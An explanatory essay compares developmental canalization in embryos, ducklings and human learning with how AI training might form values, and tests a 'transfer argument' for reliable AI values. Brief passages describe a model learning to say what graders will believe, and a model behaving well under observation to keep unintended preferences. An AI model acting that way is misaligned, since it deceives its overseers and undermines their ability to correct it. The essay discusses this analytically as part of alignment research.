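# Why the reliability of biological development may not carry over to the values of trained AI

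## Canalization and the argument that AI values could form reliably

Canalization is the tendency of development to produce the same outcome despite differences in genes, environment or chance. The biologist Conrad Hal Waddington introduced the term in 1942. Mouse embryos, for example, grow the same parts in the same places even though they differ slightly in their genes, their temperature and the number of each molecule they contain. One long-standing worry about AI is that trained systems will fail to acquire human values because those values are complicated. But mice are complicated too, and development produces them reliably, so perhaps training can produce human values reliably as well.

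Waddington started from a comparison between ordinary animals and mutants. The wild type, meaning the form of an organism that is common in nature, is "much less variable in appearance" than most mutant races, according to a remark of his that Siegal and Bergman (2002), in *Waddington’s canalization revisited*, quote. Mouse whiskers give a case that anyone can count. Ordinary mice almost always have 18 or 19 secondary whiskers on each side of the snout. Mice with a mutation called *Tabby* have fewer on average, but their number also ranges from 12 to 20, as *Cryptic Genetic Variation in Evolutionary Developmental Genetics* reports from work by Dun and Fraser. The range is the interesting part. A mutation that merely removed whiskers would shift every mouse down by about the same amount. *Tabby* mice spread out, and a few end up with more whiskers than normal mice have. The natural reading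 is that something in normal development was hiding differences between the animals, and that the mutation broke it. (The same article warns that few people have followed this work up, partly because one has to study variation in how much things vary, which is notoriously hard.)

Biologists use the term buffering for whatever in a process keeps a disturbance from changing the outcome. In *The effect of mutational robustness on the evolvability of multicellular organisms*, Jiang, Kreitman and Reinitz (2023) list three kinds of disturbance that could push development off course, which are environmental variation, genetic mutation and the noise of development itself. Waddington proposed in 1942 that natural selection had adjusted development to bring about "one definite end-result regardless of minor variations in conditions". Fruit fly wings gave him evidence of buffering against mutations.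 Very many genes affect the wing, and he had described the abnormalities that some thirty of them can cause. Yet Waddington (1956) pointed out that the mutant versions are recessive, so a fly with one altered copy of such a gene and one normal copy still grows a normal wing.

For a long time, biologists inferred this buffering from fully developed animals. Surkova, Spirov and colleagues (2009), in *Canalization of Gene Expression in the Drosophila Blastoderm*, observed it as it happened in fly embryos. In a young embryo, a protein called Bicoid is plentiful at the head end and thins out towards the tail, and its concentration partly determines where certain genes switch on or off. If a fixed threshold of Bicoid alone set the borders of these genes' activity, the borders would vary between embryos as much as the position of the threshold does. Across 88 embryos, that position had a standard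 deviation of 4.6% of the egg's length, but the gene borders varied by only about 1%.

The researchers then built a mathematical model of four of these genes, which regulate one another as well as responding to Bicoid. When they ran it with the 88 measured Bicoid profiles, the border of one gene, *hunchback*, varied by 1.3%. When they removed the other genes' influence on *hunchback* from the model, the border varied by 4.3%. Real embryos that lacked two of the other genes also had more variable borders, as the model had predicted. The genes' regulation of one another therefore keeps the borders steady, but the size of the effect is less certain. A different group measured Bicoid in live embryos and found a spread of about 2%. Surkova and colleagues attributed the larger spread in studies of fixed tissue to measurement error. If the lower figure is right, the genes roughly halve the variation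 instead of cutting it by more than three quarters.

### The valley picture

Waddington also left a picture, which has probably done more to promote the idea than any measurement. Navis, in *Epigenetic Landscape*, traces it through two of Waddington's books. In 1940 it was a sketch by John Piper of a river running down into a delta. In the better-known 1957 version, a ball sits at the top of a slope of hills and valleys. The ball represents a cell, each valley represents a path of development, and the end of each valley represents a type of tissue. If the ball is pushed a little way up the side of its valley, it rolls back. The higher and steeper the ridges, the bigger the push the ball can take and still reach the end of the same valley.

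At a fork between two valleys, by contrast, a small push decides which way the ball goes. Chemical signals in the embryo act as such pushes, sending cells down different branches when they arrive at the right moment. A second drawing shows the underside of the slope, where strings run from the surface to pegs that represent genes. The combined pull of the strings shapes the surface, with deeper valleys where they pull down harder. Because the strings also act on one another, no single gene has to dominate the result.

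When something pushes the ball off its route, it rejoins the route further down rather than returning to the spot where it was pushed. Waddington called this homeorhesis, the maintenance of a moving course, as opposed to homeostasis, the maintenance of a steady state. *Classification of transient behaviours in a time-dependent toggle switch model* explains both terms this way.

Nothing in the landscape marks one valley as the right one. *Canalization as a stabilizing principle of gene regulatory networks* (Kadelka, 2026) describes a model of a form of leukaemia in which the gene network has two stable states. In one, activated immune cells die off when they should, and in the other they survive abnormally and the patient is ill. Both states are valley floors, and nothing in the landscape moves a cell out of the second once it has settled there.

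### How a language model is trained, and where its values could come from

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next piece of text. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, and a large model has billions of them. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are useless. In pretraining, a computer runs the model over an enormous body of text and compares each prediction with what came next. It then works out whether raising or lowering each weight would have reduced the error, and moves the weight slightly in that direction. It repeats this until the predictions are good.

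The resulting model can continue almost any text in almost any voice. Developers then shape it further through post-training. One part is fine-tuning, which is more training of the same kind on a smaller set of examples, such as conversations in which an assistant behaves as the developers would like. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, graders score them, and the computer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The graders may be people or other models, and they may work from a written set of principles.

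Nobody writes values directly into an AI's weights. In this debate, an AI's values are stable dispositions that decide what the system favours across many situations, and the term does not imply that the system feels anything. These dispositions could come from several stages of training. The pretraining text contains the moral outlooks of millions of writers and their characters, so a model that predicts it well must be able to reproduce many of them. The fine-tuning examples favour some outlooks over others. The scores then push the model towards whatever the graders actually reward, which may differ from what the developers intended. Suppose the developers want honesty, but the graders cannot detect certain errors. "Tell the truth" and "say what a grader will believe" then get the same scores on every question where the graders know the answer, but the second disposition can score higher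 on questions where they do not.

Training also depends on chance. A number called the random seed sets the starting weights and the order of the data, so changing the seed produces a different network. Other disturbances include a batch of mislabelled examples, a fault in the scoring, or later fine-tuning by someone with other aims. This raises the question of whether training, like development, has valleys that lead runs with different starting points and disturbances to the same values.

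### What "reliable" can mean

That question is still too loose to answer, because a claim about robustness is only true or false once it specifies an outcome, a kind of disturbance and a size of disturbance. In the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, for example, six cells of the larva take on a fixed pattern of fates that leads to the egg-laying organ. Moghe, Hannezo and Hiiragi (2026), in *Optimality as a framework for understanding developmental robustness*, report that this pattern survives a fourfold variation in the genetic dose of one signalling molecule. Beyond that, errors appear. This result doesn't show that the worm's development is robust in general, or even that this organ would withstand a fourfold change in something else. For an AI system, the matching claim might be that a model still refuses to deceive its users whatever random seed the developers choose. That would leave open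 whether the refusal survives a few hours of hostile fine-tuning.

Low variation alone does not prove buffering either. The animals may simply have met few disturbances. *Developmental nonlinearity drives phenotypic robustness* takes from Wagner and others a definition of canalization that deals with this: it is the suppression of variation that comes from insensitivity to genetic or environmental effects. For small disturbances one can write

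spread of outcomes ≈ sensitivity × spread of disturbances

and only the first factor on the right has to do with buffering. In the fly embryo the figures for fixed tissue give a sensitivity of roughly 1.0 / 4.6, or 0.2, if all the variation in the borders came from Bicoid. The same caution applies to networks. Ten models from one company may agree because training pulls them together, or because the company trained all ten on nearly the same data by nearly the same method.

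Even with the disturbance specified, "reliable" can refer to four properties that people often confuse. The first is reaching the same outcome each time, which is all that canalization strictly means. *Chaperones, Canalization, and Evolution of Animal Forms* describes it as a decrease in variance without a change in the average. Researchers can measure it without deciding which outcome is correct. For example, in some of their computer simulations, Siegal and Bergman mutated an individual's genes and compared the result with the same individual before the mutation, whatever that individual looked like.

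Development can be reliable without reaching the intended outcome. A heat shock, a cold shock or a chemical such as ether, at the right stage of a fly's development, can produce an abnormality that closely resembles a known mutant, which biologists call a phenocopy. Some phenocopies are slight, such as a gap in one vein of the wing. In others, the halteres, the small balancing organs behind a fly's wings, turn into wings. Matsushita and Raju (2026) stress in *Evolution of phenocopying in a dynamical model of developmental trajectories* that these outcomes are specific and reproducible. An experimenter can select among them by changing the moment of the shock. So a disturbance too large for development to buffer can produce the same abnormality repeatedly instead of disordered results.

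A process may also reach the right outcome and then lose it. A finished AI model's weights don't change unless someone trains it further, but developers do this, and users put models in situations that no one anticipated during training.

The last property is the ability to return after being pushed away, which is different from resisting the push. A boulder on a flat field is hard to move but won't roll back once moved, while a ball in a valley may move easily and still return. If someone fine-tuned an honest model into a dishonest one, we could test for this property by seeing whether ordinary further training, with no special effort to repair the damage, made it honest again. High ridges around a valley supply at most three of the four properties, because they can't put the valley in the right place. The valley picture makes this easy to miss, since the ridges seem to supply all four.

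Suppose that one number could represent the value a system ends up with, that the intended value is 1.0, and that a training run succeeds if it lands between 0.9 and 1.1. Suppose also that the results of repeated runs follow a normal distribution, or bell curve.

| Average result | Standard deviation | Share of runs between 0.9 and 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.02 | practically none |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | about 14% |
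| 1.0 | 0.2 | about 38% |
| 1.0 | 0.05 | about 95% |

The process in the top row is by far the most canalized of the four, but it has the lowest success rate. It almost never succeeds because the nearest acceptable value is ten standard deviations above its average. The process with an average of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2 is ten times as variable and succeeds 38% of the time. Making the top-row process more variable while keeping its average at 0.7 would help, since a few runs would then land in the acceptable range by chance, but its success rate would never exceed about 16%.

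Stronger buffering drives the success rate towards 100% if the average outcome lies inside the acceptable range. If the average lies outside that range, stronger buffering drives the rate towards zero, so strong canalization can reliably produce the wrong result.

It can also hide the error. Somebody who ran the process in the top row ten times would probably see results between about 0.67 and 0.73, and might feel reassured by how closely they agreed. But that agreement is evidence only about the spread. Finding out how far the average is from 1.0 requires checking the results against the intention, which is the hard part for human values. Biologists seldom face this difficulty because their standard is the normal animal, which is by definition what development usually produces.

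### The small-target claim and the reply from biology

People who worry about AI values often argue that human values are a small target, so a process that aims at them will easily miss. On this view, human values have many parts and do not reduce to a short rule, and most sets of values that differ from them even a little would lead to a bad future if they controlled it. The best-known source is Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, which holds that a future not shaped by goals inherited in detail from human morality would contain almost nothing of worth.

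The essay's thesis is about what follows if the goals that steer the future are wrong. The conclusion that training will get them wrong requires a further step. Like a bare statement of robustness, both claims leave out what kind of mistake is involved and whether the system that has it takes control at once or works among people who can still correct it. How much a mistake matters depends on these details. For example, giving slightly too little weight to privacy is different from giving no weight to consent.

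Still, simple arithmetic makes the further step appealing. If human values had 100 separate parts and training got each part right with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the chance of getting all of them right would be 0.9 to the power of 100, or about 1 in 38,000. At 0.99 per part, it would be 37%. On this view, each added part makes it less likely that training gets all of them right.

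The embryo is a counterexample to the step from "complex" to "easily missed". A body has far more than 100 parts that have to be right, most rearrangements of them would be fatal, and yet animals of one species come out much the same. The arithmetic goes wrong in its inputs. With buffering, an error in one part need not stand, because other parts of the process correct it, as the fly's genes do. Raise the figure per part to 0.9999 and the chance of getting all 100 right is 99%. (The parts would not fail independently either, so the sum is only an illustration.)

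The reliability of embryonic development might suggest a hopeful conclusion about AI, that its values could form reliably too. The version of this "transfer argument" below is a reconstruction of what someone would have to believe to reach that conclusion, not a quotation from anyone who defends it.

1. Some outcomes of biological development are highly complex, and most departures from them are failures.
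2. Development reaches those outcomes reliably, despite mutations, changes of temperature and molecular noise.
3. So some processes reach complex targets reliably, and complexity alone does not make a target hard to hit.
4. The training of AI systems buffers disturbances in something like the way that development does.
5. The disturbances that arise in training are of kinds and sizes that this buffering can absorb.
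6. The outcome on which training settles is the one that the developers intend.
7. The system in training does not steer the process towards some other outcome.
8. So developers should expect AI training to reach the intended values reliably.

Line 3 is the existence claim, and line 8 is the expectation claim, which is much stronger. A single instance, such as an embryo that grows into a healthy mouse, is enough to establish the existence claim. The expectation claim is about what a particular process will do, so establishing it requires knowledge of that process.

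The existence claim looks sound, with two qualifications. First, the careful measurements behind it concern simple traits, such as the number of whiskers or the position of a border, but its force comes from the whole body, where the evidence is mostly that members of a species look alike. Second, Moghe and colleagues note that there is often a trade-off between making a pattern reproducible and making it elaborate, because more detailed structures are typically harder to repeat. So the claim should be that complexity can make a target harder to reach reliably, but does not by itself put it out of reach.

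With those qualifications, the existence claim means that the complexity of human values is not enough reason to conclude that AI will miss them. But it barely constrains the probability of success. It is compatible with AI training that works nearly every time and with training that settles at 0.7 on every run.

### Four disanalogies

The argument linking the two claims depends on lines 4 to 7, and embryos differ from AI systems in a way that counts against each of those lines.

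Evolution tuned the buffering over a very large number of generations, as lineages whose embryos coped badly with ordinary accidents left fewer descendants. No training procedure has undergone comparable selection for how reliably it produces good values. This is a reason to doubt line 4, that training buffers disturbances somewhat as development does. It isn't decisive, because buffering might also arise without selection for a particular outcome, as it did in Siegal and Bergman's simulated gene networks.

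The temperatures and mutations that an embryo meets are also mostly like those its ancestors withstood, and the worm's egg-laying organ is an example of what can happen outside that range. Developers of AI, however, keep changing the size of their models, the data and the methods, and they put the finished systems to new uses. These changes could make line 5 false, because it assumes that the buffering in training can absorb the disturbances that occur there.

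The third difference is how the target is chosen. Body plans that development could not produce dependably died out, so the outcomes that biologists now admire for their reliability had to be ones that development could reach. AI developers instead choose the values they want first, on moral or practical grounds, and then find out whether training produces them. This undermines the claim in line 6 that training settles on the intended outcome. In terms of the earlier numbers, the developers' target stays at 1.0, whereas the target for a lineage of animals could move towards whatever outcome development produced.

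Finally, organisms have little control over how they are formed. A mouse embryo has no representation of the mouse it is supposed to become and cannot prefer a different outcome. A capable AI model, by contrast, may have information about its own training, and graders score its answers, so its behaviour during training affects how training changes it next. If it already favours something other than the intended values, it might behave well under observation and so keep the preference its developers are trying to remove. This casts doubt on line 7, that the system does not steer its own formation.

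None of the four differences undermines the existence claim. The embryo is still a complex outcome that a physical process reaches dependably, however long evolution took to produce it and however friendly the conditions in which it grows. The differences also don't prove the expectation claim false, but they remove a reason for believing it. Someone who wants to keep that claim can look for direct support for lines 4 to 7 in experiments on trained networks, and would then hardly need the comparison with the embryo.

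## How reliably human values form

Bodies and values are different kinds of outcome, so the reliable growth of a mouse's whiskers is weak evidence about whether a mind will come to care about anyone. Human values are a closer comparison, because people acquire them largely by learning, as a trained AI would. If people reliably come to hold good values despite different genes and upbringings, they are a roughly suitable example for the argument that the reliability of biological development carries over to AI values. Otherwise, the argument is doubtful even for human values.

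### What genes can specify

The AI researcher Alex Turner argues that genes can't specify most human values directly. He starts with a problem in AI. Suppose developers want a system that values trees. The system will probably form a concept of a tree during training, but nobody knows beforehand which weights will encode it, or how. So the developers can't write a program in advance that finds the tree concept in the trained network and counts the trees in the system's model of the world.

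A child has to learn what death is, or what it means to cheat on a partner, and the neurons that come to represent these ideas may be in different places in different brains. Genes therefore can't specify a circuit that fires whenever a person thinks about death and makes the thought frightening. They can specify a circuit connected to the senses, because the nerve cells that carry signals from the eye are in a predictable place. For example, a circuit could respond to the rough shape of a baby's face and trigger a feeling of reward. Turner concludes that genes supply fairly simple equipment, mainly a way of learning and some crude rewards, and that human values develop from these through experience.

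One objection is that learned concepts might form in predictable places, since the brain areas that handle vision are in much the same position in most people. Turner replies that the brains of people blind from birth divide up the work very differently. A circuit wired to the usual location of the concept of a person would miss it in their brains, yet they care about others as much as anyone does. Turner put the chance that genes have access to several interesting kinds of thought at about 3%, though his estimate had earlier been as high as 8%.

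A stronger objection seems to be that animals regulated hunger, mating and responses to danger through chemical control systems long before they had large brains. Genes could tie learned ideas to these older signals, which carry more information than a face detector does. This would make the steering less crude than Turner's examples suggest. But a signal for hunger or fear is still far simpler than a commitment to fairness, so learning would have to account for most of the difference.

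### People as evidence about AI

Turner and another AI researcher, Quintin Pope, draw a hopeful inference from this. Nearly everyone comes to care about particular things in the world, such as a child, a friend or a dog. Most people would refuse to press a button that gave them the greatest possible pleasure but killed a relative, which suggests they care about the relative and not only about the good feelings the relative has brought them. Some process in the brain reliably produces this care. If genes can't specify it directly, the process must be mostly learning, guided by crude signals. Researchers could then study the process and adapt it without repeating evolution, much as the Wright brothers built an aircraft without breeding birds.

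This inference extends the existence claim from bodies to minds by giving an example of a learning process that reliably attaches motivation to things outside the learner. It is narrower than it may sound. A miser who loves gold and a tyrant who loves monuments both count as successes, because both care about real things. Turner has said that he is not claiming that, say, more than 95% of people form values one would want in an AI.

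Writers who expect AI training to go wrong often cite evolution, which selected for reproduction and produced people who use contraception. Pope thinks human learning is the better comparison. Evolution changes genes, which build a learner that then forms values, so it affects values only indirectly. Learning within a lifetime changes the brain's connections directly, as AI training does a network's weights. The genome also has far fewer adjustable parts than a brain or a large network. Researchers can also learn from billions of people, many of whom can be studied now, whereas the human species evolved only once.

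Pope once gave human learning roughly 60% of the weight in forming expectations about AI values and evolution about 4%, with the rest going to other sources such as economics and existing results in machine learning. He later wrote that he had shifted a good deal of weight towards the machine learning results.

Critics reply that developers only choose a design and a training procedure and then let training run, which makes them look more like evolution than like a brain. Turner answers that developers are like the genome, which also sets up a learner and its rewards and leaves the details to experience. That seems right, but the comparison still depends partly on evolution, because long selection produced the genome's rewards, while developers have had to choose their own.

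Still, if Turner and Pope are right, the first of the four disanalogies matters less. Evolution would have needed to tune only a modest set of rewards and learning rules, rather than a separate correction for each human value, and people could conceivably discover a set that works as well. However, nobody has yet identified the human set, and the scores that graders give to a language model's answers are not modelled on it. The fourth disanalogy is also slightly weaker, because a child, unlike an embryo, has preferences and some say in its own upbringing.

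The third disanalogy remains just as strong. Nobody chose human values in advance and then checked whether childhood produced them. People judge their values by standards that the same process gave them, so those values unsurprisingly look broadly acceptable. The obvious alternative is to treat the brain's own reward as the target, but Pope accepts that people miss that target. The person who refuses the pleasure button has learned to care about a relative, which is hopeful, but does not pursue what the brain's learning process rewarded. Developers who train an AI by rewarding it would want to know whether to expect the care for others or the failure to pursue what was rewarded.

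### How mallard ducklings come to know their mother's call

Ordinary experience can make values form reliably, even if that reliability isn't built into the genes. The clearest demonstration comes from ducks. A mallard hen gives an assembly call to lead her ducklings out of the nest after they hatch. *Developmental and dynamic systems* notes that ducklings strongly prefer this call to those of other species, even if they were isolated in the egg. The psychologist Gilbert Gottlieb noticed that ducklings start calling before they hatch, and he wondered whether they were learning the preference from their own voices rather than inheriting it.

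Gottlieb muted some duck embryos and kept them from hearing their siblings. After hatching, the ducklings heard two maternal calls at once and could approach either. According to *Experiential Canalization of Behavioral Development* (Gottlieb, 1991), mallard ducklings respond to a repetition rate of 4 notes per second, give or take half a note, while wood ducklings respond to a fall in pitch at 1,200 hertz, give or take 200. An embryo's call sounds nothing like a hen's to a human listener, but it contains the relevant feature in an abstract form. Mallard ducklings that had not heard embryos' calls responded to other species' hens as readily as to their own. Hearing ducklings' calls after hatching did not make up for this. The calls also change after hatching and no longer contain the relevant features.

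The preference therefore depends on experience, but to count as canalizing, that experience must also protect the preference from disturbances such as the call of a foreign species. Gottlieb (1987) had found that muted mallard embryos would acquire a preference for a chicken's or a wood duck's maternal call if he exposed them to it. In those tests, the ducklings chose between the chicken and wood duck calls, without a mallard call as an option. In the 1991 work, muted ducklings could become attached to a foreign call even when the mallard call was playing at the same time, but hearing their own contact calls as embryos protected ducklings from this. Gottlieb admitted that he had not believed the preference for the mallard call could be overridden in this way.

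A related experiment complicates the result. Ducklings with working voices heard a chicken's call from before hatching until 48 hours after, some in isolation and some with other ducklings. Only those kept with other ducklings came to prefer the chicken's call, and they still preferred it at 65 hours. Hearing the call only before or only after hatching did not produce this preference.

| Embryonic calls heard | Company of other ducklings | Foreign call heard | Later preference |
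|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | None | Mallard |
| No | No | None | No clear preference for mallard |
| No | No | Chicken | Chicken |
| Yes | No | Chicken | No preference for chicken |
| Yes | Yes | Chicken, before and after hatching | Chicken |

The bottom row is hard to explain if normal experience simply protects ducklings and abnormal experience leaves them vulnerable, since the company of other ducklings is normal. In other work, ducklings followed a stuffed mallard hen for 30 minutes. They later preferred her to a stuffed hen of another species, but only if they had been free to interact with their siblings. Company may make ducklings readier to attach to whatever parent is around. That is harmless in a real nest, because the hen that is calling is a mallard.

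The ducklings also fit Turner's picture rather well. The embryo needs only a voice with roughly the right rhythm and the ability to learn from hearing it, so its genes do not have to describe the hen's call and wire that description to the right part of the brain.

Gottlieb took his results as evidence against the habit of crediting canalization to genes alone. Turkheimer and Gottesman (1991), in *Individual Differences and the Canalization of Human Behavior*, replied that psychologists already knew genes and experience work together. They also asked whether experience can affect behaviour without canalizing it. It can, as in the case of the chicken's call. Hearing the embryo's own call does canalize the preference, because it makes the preference less sensitive to foreign calls.

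Their more useful suggestion is to picture a surface, which biologists call a reaction norm, whose height is the average outcome for each combination of genes and environment. For a trait that every member of a species shares, the surface is flat across the usual range of genes and environments. For the duckling's preference, it is flat across natural nests but drops where embryos hear no calls at all. Someone who studied only wild ducklings would never find that drop. A developer could make the same mistake with AI. Every model so far may have behaved decently because of something in its training data that nobody thought important, and a later model's training data might lack it.

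### What people share and where they differ

Researchers cannot deprive children of ordinary experiences to see which values fail to form, so we know little about how human values depend on experience. Evidence has to come from existing differences between people and between cultures.

Some moral judgements turn up almost everywhere. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) searched ethnographic records of 60 societies for seven kinds of conduct, including helping relatives, returning favours, acting bravely and respecting other people's property. In 961 of the 962 cases where the records showed how people judged the conduct, they judged it good. The exception was in Chuuk, in Micronesia, where stealing openly from others could earn admiration as a display of dominance. The agreement is impressive, but it concerns what people praise, and leaves open how much they will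 give up for it, whom they extend it to, and what they do when two of these goods conflict. Two societies that praise both loyalty to family and respect for property can still disagree about whether a father should steal to feed his children.

Agreement within one culture can also make a trait look more universal than it is. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. The visual system produces this effect automatically, but its strength varies between societies. In 1966, Segall and colleagues reported tests of people from 16 societies. American undergraduates saw the lines as equal only when one was about a fifth longer than the other, while San foragers of the Kalahari were not measurably affected. The researchers suggested that growing up among buildings with square corners helps to produce the illusion. If that is right,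 a psychologist who tested only Americans would have mistaken an effect of their surroundings for a fixed feature of human sight. Values probably depend on surroundings at least as much as the perception of lines does.

People also differ within a culture, and twin studies are the usual way to look for the causes. Identical twins share essentially all their genes, and fraternal twins share about half of those that vary, so if identical twins are more alike in some trait, genes probably contribute to it. Turkheimer and Gottesman describe an example in which intelligence test scores at six months correlated at 0.66 for both kinds of twins. By age six, the correlation had risen to 0.85 for identical twins but had barely changed for fraternal twins. A common rough estimate of the genetic share of the variation is twice the gap between the two correlations, which here gives zero at six months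 and about 38% at six years.

The most worrying value-related trait to study with this method is callousness, a lack of guilt and of concern for other people's feelings. In *Evidence for substantial genetic risk for psychopathy in 7-year-olds*, Viding, Blair and colleagues (2005) used teachers' ratings of twins and attributed about two thirds of the difference between very callous children and the average child to genes. So some children seem to acquire much less concern for others than their classmates do, despite growing up in broadly similar conditions. This is not surprising on Turner's account, because if crude signals steer the learning of values, a change in those signals could lead the same kind of childhood to a different result.

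Upbringing can still change a trait that has a large genetic share. *Developmental–Behavioral Initiation of Evolutionary Change* (Gottlieb, 2002) describes an experiment in which Hood and Cairns bred one line of mice for high aggression and another for low aggression. They normally kept the males alone from weaning until the test, three or four weeks later, when each met another male for the first time. Under those conditions, the two lines attacked at very different rates. When Hood and Cairns raised half of the males in groups instead, the difference between the lines disappeared among those males. A geneticist who saw only the isolated mice would have been right to call the difference genetic, but that conclusion would not have applied to mice raised in groups.

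Some human values form more reliably than others. Caring about some people and things outside oneself, and recognising certain cooperative acts as good, are about as close to canalized as any learned values are known to be. People vary a great deal in how far their care extends, how they rank it against self-interest, and which good they put first when two conflict. Many of the hard questions about what an AI should do concern these more variable values, so a developer who wanted an AI to have "human values" in these respects would first have to decide which people's values to use.

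### Whether care depends on equal power

Even widely shared values may have formed partly because of circumstances that an AI would not be in. Most people live among others of roughly equal strength and can't win every conflict by destroying the opposition. Someone who is healthy and rich today may fall ill tomorrow, and so has a selfish reason to support rules that protect the weak. Once such rules exist, people may extend them to those who were never strong. An AI that never expected to be weak would lack that selfish reason. Critics of Turner and Pope point out that people generally treat animals, which have little power over them, much worse than they treat one another.

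Institutions raise a similar problem because they give people self-interested reasons to behave well. According to *Alignment is social*, the fundamental alignment challenge of human societies is getting self-interested people to act in ways that are good for others. If a shopkeeper gives correct change partly because cheats lose customers, that is only partial evidence of honesty. So people's decent behaviour makes decent values seem to form more reliably than they do, by an amount that is hard to estimate. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues observe in *AI alignment is a human problem* that social norms and institutions do not yet constrain AI systems.

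The objection doesn't explain everything, because people can care about others who have much less power. Most parents love their small children despite having enormous power over them, and some people give up meat for the sake of animals that could never repay or punish them. But parental love extends to only a few people, and those who give up meat for animals are a minority. Many rulers with nearly unlimited power have behaved terribly, though people who seek such power may not be typical.

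Pope replies to critics that the wide variation in human kindness shows that its causes can be stronger than they are in the average person. If kindness had already reached a ceiling, people would differ little in it. He also points out that finding an exceptionally kind person takes little selection. Picking the best of 1,000 people requires about 10 bits of information, because halving a group of 1,000 ten times leaves roughly one. On this view, developers need to understand what made the kindest people kind and then strengthen it, rather than copy the average person. Similarly, no bird can lift a ton, but aircraft that can do so rely on the same principles that keep a bird in the air.

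This is a good reason to study the causes of care, but applying it to powerful AI depends on how strongly kindness in ordinary life correlates with kindness when given unchecked power, which nobody has measured. Suppose both follow bell curves. Someone at the one-in-a-thousand level in ordinary life is 3.1 standard deviations above the average. If the correlation is 0.9, that person should on average be about 2.8 standard deviations above the average when given unchecked power. If it is 0.3, the figure falls to about 0.9. The aircraft comparison is also too favorable, because engineers can calculate how lift changes with the size and speed of a wing, but nobody has comparable equations for kindness.

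Pope's answer also does little to help the expectation claim. People vary widely in how much they care about others, which means that slightly different genes and childhoods can lead human learning to noticeably different values. This is tolerable among people partly because the callous are a minority whom others can restrain. A company that trains one model and runs millions of copies gets a single draw from the distribution of values its training produces, and every copy has the same values.

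## Selection of buffering over many generations

Every mouse that ever lived was a test of mouse development, under conditions that included hot summers, poor food and new mutations. Natural selection favored the ways of developing that still produced mice able to survive and reproduce. A training recipe, meaning the combination of network design, data, scoring and settings that a developer uses to train a model, has a far shorter record, and developers may have used it at full size only once.

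Simulations of evolving gene networks suggest that buffering can appear without selection for a particular outcome, which would make the shorter record less important.

### A model of development with ten genes

The biologist Andreas Wagner published the basic model in 1996, and Siegal and Bergman later generalised it. The model represents development as a few genes switching one another on and off until the pattern stops changing.

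An individual's genotype is a square table of numbers, the matrix W. The entry wᵢⱼ gives the effect of gene j on gene i. A positive number means that j activates i, a negative number means that j represses it, and zero means that j has no effect. Each gene also has an activity level s, which runs from −1 (fully off) to +1 (fully on), and all individuals start from the same levels. At every step, the computer adds up the influences on each gene and turns the sum into that gene's next level:

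sᵢ(t + 1) = f( Σⱼ wᵢⱼ sⱼ(t) ), where f(x) = 2 / (1 + e^(−ax)) − 1

The function f squeezes any sum into the range from −1 to +1. Siegal and Bergman normally set a to 100, which makes f almost a switch that turns the gene on when the sum is positive and off when it is negative. The computer repeats the step up to 100 times. If the levels settle, the final pattern is the individual's phenotype; otherwise, development has failed and the individual dies.

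Two genes are enough to show how such a network can absorb a mutation. Suppose that genes A and B activate each other with strength 1 and that both start on. Each keeps the other on, so the pattern is stable. Now suppose a mutation reverses B's effect on A, from 1 to −1. B turns A off, which turns B off, which turns A back on, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. If A had also activated itself with strength 2, the sum at A after the same mutation would be 2 − 1 = 1, which is still positive, so both genes would stay on. The extra connection does not change the normal network's phenotype and matters only when something, such as a mutation, disrupts the network.

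### Buffering without a favoured outcome

Siegal and Bergman gave each individual 10 genes and started with a population of 500 copies of one random network that settled into a stable pattern, which became the ideal phenotype. In each generation, random pairs produced offspring, which took each row of the matrix from one parent or the other, and about one offspring in ten carried a new mutation. An offspring that settled then survived with probability e^(−D/σ), where D is the distance between its phenotype and the ideal, and a larger σ means weaker selection. If one of the ten genes is off when it should be on, D is 0.1, and the chance of survival is 37% under strong selection (σ = 0.1) and 90% under weaker selection (σ = 1).

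The simulation ran for 400 generations, or 200,000 individuals in all. To measure buffering, the researchers changed one connection in an individual at random, ran its development again and recorded how much the phenotype changed. They did this ten times for each of the 500 individuals.

Under strong selection for an ideal phenotype, sensitivity to mutation fell steeply within a small number of generations. It fell about as quickly under weaker selection, and it also fell when the researchers removed the ideal and let every individual that settled survive, so selection for the ideal was not needed to produce the buffering. Parents with robust networks may still have had an advantage, because more of their offspring settled. To remove any such advantage, the researchers let each pair keep producing offspring until one settled, and sensitivity still fell.

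Densely connected networks gained the most. Among networks with three quarters of the possible connections, the share of single mutations that stopped a network from settling fell from 27% before evolution to 5% after 400 generations.

This supports the transfer argument, because training also has to settle into a stable state. Developers abandon runs in which the error grows out of control and drop designs that often fail this way. If buffering tends to come with any process that must settle, training could have it without millions of years of tuning.

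The details are less reassuring. Even the most permissive simulation threw out the unstable networks in each of its 400 generations, so it removed selection for a particular outcome but kept selection for reaching some outcome. Random networks without that history were much more fragile. And the buffering protected whatever pattern the population happened to have. With no ideal to hold them in place, the populations drifted well away from the founder's phenotype while they became more robust. (Rünneburger and Le Rouzic later found in similar simulations that the amount of buffering also depends on which outcome selection favours.)

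Siegal and Bergman admitted that it is hard to imagine a natural case in which development has to be stable but its result doesn't matter. Their closest example was a species colonising a territory with almost unlimited resources. AI training may be a better example. A developer who checks only that the training error has fallen will accept any values compatible with a low error. A long series of such checks could make training reliably reproduce values that nobody chose.

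### What plays the part of generations

The number of trials that produced a trained model depends on what counts as a trial. Gradient descent, the training procedure, adjusts the network's weights in a great many small steps. But these steps all change a single network, which does not compete with other networks or reproduce. They are more like learning within a single lifetime, which is why Pope preferred that comparison to one with evolution.

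Training may still create a kind of buffering. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, cite earlier evidence that gradient descent tends to end in flat regions, where small changes to the weights barely raise the error. This protects performance on the training data. A disposition that has no effect on that performance is left unprotected, since it could change without raising the error.

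A whole training run looks more like the life of one organism. Each run normally starts from fresh random weights and inherits nothing directly from the run before, though developers often post-train several versions of one pretrained model, and text written by older models ends up in the training data for newer ones. Full-size runs are so expensive that even a rich company makes few of them.

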